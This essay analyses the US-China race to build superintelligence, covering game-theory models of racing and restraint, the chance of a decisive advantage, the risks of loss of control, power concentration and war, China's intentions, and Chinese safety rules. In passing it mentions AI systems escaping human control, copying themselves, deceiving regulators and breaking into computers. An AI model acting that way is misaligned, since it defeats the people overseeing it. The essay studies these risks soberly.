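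Now suppose that the rival will race whatever happens. Restraint no longer makes anyone safer, and it halves the chance of winning, so racing is better for every v below 1. The person who put v at 0.7 and favoured restraint now favours racing, only because their belief about Beijing's intentions has changed.

The belief that the rival will race regardless needn't be certain either. At v = 0.7, a 29 per cent chance is enough to make racing the better policy, and at v = 0.9 it takes about 71 per cent. So someone who thinks fairly well of a Chinese-led future can still favour racing because they are moderately suspicious of China's plans. Conversely, someone who wrongly assumes that Beijing would reciprocate restraint, or that its rule would be nearly as good as any other, will hold back when racing is the better choice.

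Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a similar example in *The Manhattan Trap*. They imagine an America on the verge of superintelligence that gives itself a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China goes ahead, which ends either in loss of control or in a decisive Chinese advantage. A state that cares only about its own survival counts those two outcomes as equally bad, which means setting v at zero, so it accepts the 10 per cent risk and builds. If the Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, America would do better to stop once v was above roughly 0.56. Katzke and Futerman also recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the fear that the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere. He said he would rather have accepted slavery under the Nazis than have run the chance of ending mankind.

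The formula uses the same value of d whichever country wins, so it also rests on an easily missed belief about China, that its developers would be exactly as careful as American ones. It counts every American win as 1, whether Congress or three executives end up in charge of the AI. It leaves out war, outcomes in which both countries have powerful AI and neither dominates, and everyone outside the two countries. It also covers only two policies, although a government could test its own models carefully while refusing to sell chips to China.

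### Whether the other side would hold back

When people call the race a prisoner's dilemma, they mean something close to the case of a rival who races regardless. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did than if both did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, analyses the race in those terms. The argument doesn't require the rival to be China. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, notes that the "they" in "if we don't build it, they will" can be DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, though it is especially likely to be China.

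Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise one side's payoffs in three steps. They first lower the payoff when both sides race, because they think a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit. They then lower the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage may not be available. Finally, they raise the payoff when neither side races, because cooperation could reduce the risks.

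| Outcome | Racing advocates' view | After the dangers | After doubts about decisive advantage | After cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back if the other will and to race if the other won't. With the dangers alone, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Even when doubts about decisive advantage are added, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. Only the last step gives either country a reason to hold back, and that step depends on China being willing and able to cooperate. On these payoffs, the case against racing depends on an assumption about China as much as the case for racing does.

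Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, with a much larger reward for cooperation. They give each side 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A lone racer gets 2 and the side left behind gets 0. On those payoffs, holding back makes sense if there is more than a one in nine chance that the other side will too. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the chance has to be more than one in three. Neither threshold deserves much trust, since the payoffs are made up and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to look only at the order of the payoffs. But the thresholds show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. Katzke and Futerman also point out that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see.

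Root (2026) reached a compatible result for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He extended his model of the race to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. So not everyone who models the race formally concludes that the two countries are stuck in it.

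Restraint need not depend entirely on trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (of the "AI War" advertisement). Under the proposal, each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, so that nobody could build it. This could delay superintelligence. But if data centres became hard to sabotage, only missiles could back up the threat, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without giant data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

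They don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what, which is the hardest case for opponents of racing. They reply that this certainty is unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. That may well be right, but it is a factual claim about the Chinese government that game theory can't establish.

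### Whether first place would be decisive

If AI can't deliver a decisive advantage, coming second is much less frightening. The loser can catch up, and the other countries together can resist the winner. In the example above, v would rise towards 1 even for someone with a very low opinion of the CCP.

Mateusz separates the claim that such AI could exist from the claim that America could build it soon enough to make trying worthwhile. He accepts that being much stronger than an opponent often isn't enough, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq is a doubtful example, since the invasion did topple the government. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants use Stone Age technology and have driven off attempts at contact. This mostly shows that nobody has wanted the island enough to take it by brutal means. His better point is that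 advocates of racing want to dominate by morally acceptable means, which takes far more power than dominating by any means available.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how big a lead in AI would have to be to give one country control over another. If AI advances through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might control one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Several things tend to keep rivals close together. A follower can train its model on the answers of the leader's model. Spies can steal the finished model, since people generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop a determined great power. And a country that sees itself falling fatally behind can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

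Nuclear deterrence is the hardest test for a decisive advantage, since China could still destroy American cities after losing an AI race. To prevent this, the winner would need to find and destroy China's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report his view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) but are less confident, comparing people who speculate about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help advocates of racing much, because they can't promise that a superintelligence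 would disarm China if nobody can guess what it could do.

The best argument that a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage rests on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at a rising speed. Rendall and his co-authors quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade seems likely if nobody slows down. At that average rate, a six-month lead equals about five years of ordinary progress. That is a serious military advantage, but the United States has had leads of that size over nuclear-armed countries before without being able to disarm them. In a much faster burst, the same lead could amount to decades of progress, and that possibility is hard to rule out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a faster explosion makes the country that started it more likely to lose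 control, in which case no country has the advantage.

These doubts make a decisive advantage less likely but don't rule it out. A cautious government might prepare for a 10 per cent chance that a rival will dominate the world, just as it might prepare for a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI, and it would be odd to take only one of these risks seriously.

### The dangers of racing itself

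Katzke and Futerman accept nearly everything that advocates of racing believe and argue that racing is still a mistake. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, progress must be very fast, because rivals would otherwise have time to copy it or interfere. But faster progress leaves researchers less time to learn how to control each new system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army in the world. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how large the risk is, though their argument implies that anyone who raises their estimate of the military advantage must also raise their estimate of the danger.

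Advocates of racing can answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that powerful models may do much of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in this. But if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Some of the necessary work is also political, and better models will not make legislatures and diplomats write laws and treaties twice as fast.

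Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes a simpler objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), which is that people can race even when speed isn't in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get such a prize. Nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities pull is a poor reason to pull harder.

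Grace's objection applies even to a rival who can't be persuaded to stop. In the worked example, racing against such a rival was always the better choice because joining the race left the danger, d, at 0.2. If joining raised d to 0.4, racing would be better only for v below about 0.44. So even proof that China was racing as fast as it could would not settle whether America should race.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that whoever controlled an American AI able to overpower China, perhaps a single company or a few officials, could overpower Congress and the courts too. A race increases this risk because it favours speed and secrecy. Rendall and his co-authors raise the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who hoped that an American lead would protect the world from permanent dictatorship. The objection weakens the premise that a Chinese win would be much worse, without requiring a better opinion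 of the CCP. People usually compare China's current government with the American government its founders intended, which might not survive a race.

Katzke and Futerman think the remaining danger is war, because China might attack American data centres or chip factories rather than let the United States gain a permanent advantage. They see three ways America could avoid this. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing either. America might keep its project secret, but the buildings, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to be careful. Good security wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the results.

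Rendall and colleagues take the risk of war seriously but are less sure that China would strike first. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also worry that a race would raise the risk of war over Taiwan, with its chip factories.

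Two of these papers share two authors, and Mateusz and Katzke both worked at Convergence Analysis, so the critics' agreement counts for less than it would if the papers were independent. The critics also disagree about how Beijing would react. If Chinese leaders don't believe in decisive advantage, an American project is less likely to start a war, but there is also no Chinese project to beat. An advocate of racing could reply that America should get ahead now, before Chinese leaders change their minds. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker against that reply, because they assume that states act only to protect themselves from a threat they already see. But an advocate who makes that reply can hardly also claim that China forced America to race.

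## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

When Americans say that China is racing too, they can mean any of four things.

1. The Chinese government wants powerful AI.
2. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI.
3. The government is directing a national push for AGI.
4. The government wants superintelligence so that it can dominate the world.

The first claim is plainly true, and the second is now hard to doubt. As of October 2026, there is little public evidence for the third and almost none for the fourth. People often argue for the fourth with evidence that supports only the first, such as Beijing's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. The argument for racing depends on the fourth claim, or at least on a reason to think that the companies' work would lead to the same result.

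### What the plans ask for

The 2030 ambition comes from the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. In those years the government mostly wanted AI for facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. *An anon asks the question*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2025, is an imaginary debate between a Believer and a Skeptic about whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic points out that the government spent only about $300 million on its much-advertised "AI megaproject", spread across dozens of small research projects.

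The Chinese government's current programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI across the economy, much as Internet+ tried to spread the web in 2015. Transformer points out that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in it. Its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison is ambitious, but countries grew rich and strong from electricity by using it widely, and having it first mattered much less.

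In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, the government promises to encourage several lines of research, including AI agents and robotics, and to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes it as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, gives the line in Chinese and English and notes that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The poster concluded that the planners probably didn't understand what they were writing about. That conclusion assumes the planners meant the same thing by the phrase as an AI researcher in San Francisco would. They may have understood it and wanted to keep the option open without committing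 to much.

Other parts of the plan are more forceful. It commits to better AI chips and to research on new model architectures and core algorithms, according to AI News' *China’s five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields.

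This is good evidence that the government wants powerful AI. But it has similar ambitions for quantum computers, and a government that expected one technology to decide who rules the world would probably not list it alongside others. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* says the plan focuses on getting AI used across the economy. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models.

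The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. This is a real concern for the Pentagon, but either country's military can want better drones without believing in superintelligence.

### The Chinese term for AGI

The plan's phrase for general AI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Chinese speakers use it to translate "AGI", but it can equally well mean "general-purpose AI", because *tongyong* is an ordinary word for things with many uses (it is also the "General" in the Chinese name of General Motors). A chatbot that can translate a contract and write computer code already fits that looser sense.

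In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the CCP's most senior officials, called for the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's Believer takes this as the start of serious AGI ambitions. The Skeptic answers that party newspapers usually explain such announcements afterwards, and that a *People's Daily* article did so a couple of months later, referring to the meeting and contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do many different tasks. The industry ministry then included the subject in a funding round along with the metaverse and humanoid robots, and supported data centres with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

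High Capacity, another newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology at a later Politburo study session but did not mention AGI.

The Skeptic is convincing about 2023, but the wording can't settle every case, because Chinese executives use the same phrase when they plainly mean human-level AI. Some people close to the government have also been blunter, in terms that can't be explained by loose translation. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Laboratory, who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* about a transition from weak AI to strong AI and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

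*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what people said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Such an AI would count as AGI in San Francisco too, but most Chinese developers don't seem to share the belief that its arrival will be the turning point in history. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told Transformer that in Chinese discussions he rarely finds the heroic American story of one lab carrying humanity into a new era. "AGI" is also a marketing slogan. Qian, in *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles".

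### What the companies want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng calls it the company's destination. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, talks about research on superintelligence and wants to lead the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that Tang and Yang spoke with senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing in January 2026. But Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

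Alibaba is the most important case, because it has far more money than the start-ups. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI now seemed certain and would lead to a superintelligence able to improve itself. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Before that, Afra writes, Chinese technologists talked about AGI constantly but didn't believe in it. A few days after Wu's speech, NBC News reported on the new talk of superintelligence in China, and Rendall and colleagues cite that article as a contrary sign.

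Wu was more specific at the next year's conference, where he announced plans for a model with between 5 and 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Alibaba's flagship model has 2.4 trillion. According to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026), he also said that the company's researchers had made "meaningful" progress in getting models to improve themselves with limited human involvement, an ability that an intelligence explosion would depend on. Alibaba's stated ambitions now look much like those of an American lab.

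Wu may not mean all of it. Alibaba's shares rose by about 5 per cent on the day, and ChinaTalk's editor thought investors' enthusiasm was the best explanation for the company's new tone. But American executives have the same reason to talk up AGI, and few people conclude from this that OpenAI isn't trying to build it.

Chinese companies are also close enough behind that their aims matter. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, consistently close most of the gap to the best models within months. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make some of the strongest open models. Chinese developers make some of their progress by training on the answers of American models, and they get some of their chips from smugglers. These practices show that the companies badly want to keep up, but not that they intend to rule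 the world, since a company that only wanted to sell a cheaper chatbot would do the same things. A developer that depends on copying the leader will also find it hard to get ahead.

Still, the case for racing doesn't depend on the Politburo believing in superintelligence today. If Alibaba or DeepSeek came close to building it, the government could take over the company or tell it what to do. That makes the second claim more troubling than it looks. But this argument is about what the government might do later, and people who make it should say so instead of claiming that a state project already exists.

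### Money and chips

A national push for AGI would need a great deal of money and computing power, and China is well behind on both. Business Day's *China’s Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) compares Alibaba's latest data-centre target with the capacity of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also builds AI. The other comparisons below come from Transformer and ChinaTalk. Stargate is a data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners.

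| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Alibaba: $52.4 billion for cloud and AI over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year (announced in 2025) | Capital spending in 2024 alone: Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
| Bank of China: about $28 billion a year for five years, spread over the whole AI industry | Stargate: an intended $100 billion a year |
| Zhipu: about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock-market listing | Microsoft: $13 billion invested in OpenAI |
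| Alibaba: a target of more than 20 gigawatts by 2032 | SpaceX: about 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, with a target of more than 10 in 2027 |

The comparisons are inexact because some of the totals cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. But Alibaba's investment in AI infrastructure was the largest any private Chinese company had made, and it averaged about a twelfth per year of what the three American companies spent in 2024. The Bank of China's money is also less focused on AGI than it sounds, since it covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and algorithms. ChinaTalk's Skeptic doubts that cautious state bankers would risk it on a breakthrough.

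The gap is better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions. Export controls keep the best chips out of China, and a country that wanted AGI but couldn't buy the hardware would also spend less and talk more about efficiency and practical uses. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese labs while they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. She was explaining why China isn't racing, but a hawk could reasonably take her argument as a reason to expect a race if China got the chips.

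China's use of the chips it already has is better evidence. By one estimate, the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, their owners spread them over many small data centres and left a lot of them underused. A government that had few chips and believed AGI would decide its future would gather them in one place. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders start doing this in 2026. But Transformer reported in the spring of 2026 that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise compute, and nothing public since suggests it has.

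Chinese companies have found ways around the shortage. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Labs therefore still do most of their largest training runs on recent Nvidia hardware, accessed through partners abroad. This helps the companies a good deal, but a secret state project could hardly run in rented foreign data centres. Domestic hardware may become good enough, though. Alibaba says its new V900 chip, due for mass production in early 2027, can work in clusters of up to 500,000 chips.

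The state has also become more involved in individual companies. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that its valuation depends partly on expected state support. Central and local governments want shares in other start-ups too, but many founders resist because state ownership makes it harder to sell abroad. This involvement gives the government more control over AI than it had in 2024, but a government can buy shares in a promising company for ordinary reasons. According to Graylin, regional officials have to show results in jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability.

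### *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

The best-known case against the fourth claim is Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which compares the rhetoric of the AI race with the reality. He criticizes what he calls the strong version of the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes part of his definition, in which the strong version assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep or even widen its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader make its advantage permanent.

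He denies that China is running such a race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

*China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article in The Wire China by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan Project for it. They also point to a 2024 party resolution on reform that led to a law giving private companies more protection, which is the opposite of what a state would do if it were preparing to commandeer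 its AI industry.

This is persuasive about the government in 2025. But the paper's conclusion is about who tells the story, and a story could be true even if only Americans tell it. Even as a claim about who tells it, "almost entirely" holds only for the strong version. Gao Wen wrote about great-power competition for a Chinese audience, and the chairman of the Bank of China called large AI models a pillar of national security when he announced the bank's fund. Both stopped well short of saying that China should reach superintelligence first and dominate the world, which is the part Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction.

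The writers who reject the strong version also rely on one another. Rendall and colleagues draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh and ChinaTalk, Transformer's article is based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and High Capacity cites ChinaTalk on the meaning of the Chinese term, so their agreement amounts to two or three independent judgments. The policy texts and the scattered chips are better support because anyone can check them.

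Chinese companies also give their models away, which is further evidence against the fourth claim. If China's leaders believed that whoever had the best AI would rule, they would be foolish to let Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that any American can download. Instead, the government has promoted open models at home and abroad. The companies presumably publish for commercial reasons, and the lab leaders Graylin met said nobody in government had pressed them to stop.

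That could be changing. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced AI models. They had met with large companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released. Graylin suggests three reasons why this doesn't match what the labs told him: the labs may not have heard yet, officials may be divided, or the plan may be narrower than it sounds. Export limits would remove one of the clearer signs that Beijing isn't seeking dominance, but they wouldn't prove that it is (Washington has restricted AI exports for years).

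### What outsiders can't see

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi and his colleagues say about superintelligence in private. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing, unlike Washington, holds no open hearings that produce a public record, so scholars have to infer its intentions from official messages and from how its rules change. The evidence about China is therefore more circumstantial than the evidence about the United States.

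Official messages are also easy to explain away. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. ChinaTalk's Believer replies that Ding said this only to avoid alarming the Americans. The Believer may be right, but someone who dismisses every calm statement as deceptive and takes every boast at face value will conclude that China is racing whatever its officials say.

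The lack of public evidence makes a vast state project to build superintelligence much less likely, but a modest secret one only slightly less likely. The central government uses Five-Year Plans to tell ministries, provinces and state banks what it wants, and a national push that needed thousands of officials would be hard to run without putting something in writing. Its enormous data centres would also be visible to satellites, as Katzke and Futerman noted. A small secret programme would leave fewer traces, and China has worked in secret before. Under Mao it built nuclear weapons and a satellite in a secret effort now known as "two bombs, one satellite". According to ChinaTalk, Xi invokes that kind of mobilisation in general terms but hasn't applied it to AGI.

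Chinese aims could also change quickly. The investor Allen Zhu called believers in AGI delusional, and a year later said that DeepSeek was almost making him a believer. The policy swings that Singer and Sheehan traced suggest that officials can change course too. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won its debate, especially on government policy, but warned that this verdict applied only to early 2025. It said the sign of a real shift would be the government or large investors concentrating resources while changing their public tone. By October 2026 Alibaba's tone had changed a great deal, but the government's had changed only slightly. The state's stake in DeepSeek is a step towards concentrating resources, though most of the chips remain dispersed.

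Even if the Chinese government changed its mind and decided to race, it would need more time to get the hardware. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought China was about five years away from a usable domestic version of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The American members of Congress he cites expected Chinese chips to match Nvidia's H200, which is already behind Nvidia's newest products, in 2028. The government could pool existing chips sooner, but it would have to connect them, adapt the software and persuade their owners to give them up. The rest of the world would probably have months to notice, and perhaps longer. But an American project that began only then would have lost those months, and for someone who expects a short intelligence explosion, that is reason enough not to wait.

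## How do people and institutions in China see AI risk, and would Beijing cooperate on safety?

American restraint on AI makes much more sense if China would hold back too. Some people doubt that it would because they think fear of an AI catastrophe is a Western preoccupation. Others think Beijing would ignore the danger, or use any American pause to get ahead. Donald Trump expressed a version of this second view when he told CBS News in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails" except that whatever Xi Jinping says goes (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). He is wrong about Chinese law, but his claim is harder to dismiss as a guess about what Xi would do if given an opportunity.

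### What the polls measure

Chinese survey respondents are unusually keen on AI. In the latest annual poll by the market-research company Ipsos (2026), 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about it and 77 per cent expected it to improve the economy. In the 2024 poll, 80 per cent of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI excited them, compared with 34 per cent of Americans. Decades of fast growth, in which new technology usually made life better, may explain some of the difference.

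A question about products can't measure fear of catastrophe, though. Someone can love a translation app and still worry about an AI that its makers can't switch off. In India 79 per cent of respondents were excited and 63 per cent were nervous, so at least 42 per cent were both. In China 79 per cent said they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway. Still, Ipsos describes Indians and Thais as much more nervous than the Chinese, so people in China probably don't feel much dread alongside their enthusiasm.

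Ipsos polls people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and better off than the population as a whole. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The rise from 80 to 83 per cent could easily be noise.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. These are China's two leading universities, and their students will include many of the country's future officials and engineers. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and the students also strongly supported government regulation of AI. These views are compatible. Most people think aircraft do more good than harm and still want them inspected. But the survey covers only two universities and is old for this subject, because the students answered before DeepSeek's R1 and before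 AI agents began breaking into other people's computers.

The polls give no sign of public pressure on Beijing to slow down. They don't show that Chinese people would object if it did.

### What Chinese scientists and institutions have written

Several prominent Chinese scientists have said publicly that they worry about an AI catastrophe. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together for Track II talks, in which participants don't represent their governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the statements from these meetings. The Ditchley statement called for coordinated global action. The Beijing statement set out "red lines" for AI, including copying itself without human help and deceiving regulators.

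A third statement, from the dialogues' Venice meeting in September 2024, urged governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists three of the statement's Chinese signatories: Zhang Hongjiang; Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has advised the Chinese government on AI.

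The Chinese scientists' signatures refute the claim that only Westerners worry about AI risk, but they are weaker evidence of the government's views. Scientists who attend such meetings are likely to be worried already and give up little by signing, and the Chinese scientists also know what their Western colleagues like to hear.

Siddiqui and his co-authors partly avoided this last problem by leaving out international declarations and comparing what Chinese and American institutions say at home. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and marked 430 passages about AI's risks or governance. Two authors then graded how far the countries agreed on each subject.

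| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; testing models, including by attacking them |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

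The countries agree most about fairly ordinary matters and less consistently about catastrophic risks. TC260, a Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards, mentioned AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then removed the mention from a later draft. A state-linked institute tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but classed such advice as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or escapes human control, but much more in the American ones.

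The grades depend heavily on judgment, since the researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they had coded the passages. The American evidence is also out of date, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. This matters when using the study to judge whether China would stick to a common position, because the United States has already dropped much of its own side.

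### China's rules

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register public generative AI that could sway opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before releasing it. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so on paper China has more safeguards.

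But Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes. The rules require a company to show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values". A model that gives the approved answers about Taiwan could still help someone make a pathogen.

Official Chinese documents have begun to mention catastrophic risks from AI. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. In September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency team updated their AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and the update added "prevent loss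 of control" as a principle.

Zhang and colleagues think the emergency plan shows that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. The plan is weak evidence of this because it lists "AI security" alongside network data security, and the term could mean leaked data or faked videos. The governance framework is better evidence because it names the catastrophes, but it is only guidance, which companies may ignore.

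Zhang and most of his co-authors work at Chinese universities, and they want regulators to go further. They recommend frontier safety policies, which some American companies already have. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would cross a threshold, and how it will respond if a model crosses one, for example by restricting access to the model or tightening security around it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fits the first two stages of China's existing emergency system, prevention and early warning, so officials wouldn't have to import a foreign institution. The proposal is a good sign that Chinese researchers take the problem seriously, but it also implies that the government doesn't already require such policies.

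### What the companies do

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models for safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. A state-backed industry alliance oversaw the pledge. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that added a promise to assess the risk of abuse in "frontier fields".

The most detailed Chinese plan for managing the risks of the most advanced models comes from outside the big companies. The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published this framework in July 2025. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more oversight and protection before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to stop developing it or keep it from the public. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and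 spread, and the framework names existing tests of biological knowledge that developers can use to check for this. The laboratory and Concordia offered the framework as a template for others, so its effect depends mainly on whether companies adopt it.

Outsiders can see much less of what companies do. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese labs are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation abroad, where they already have trouble winning trust. Even if a company is careful in private, an American government can't base an agreement on precautions it can't see.

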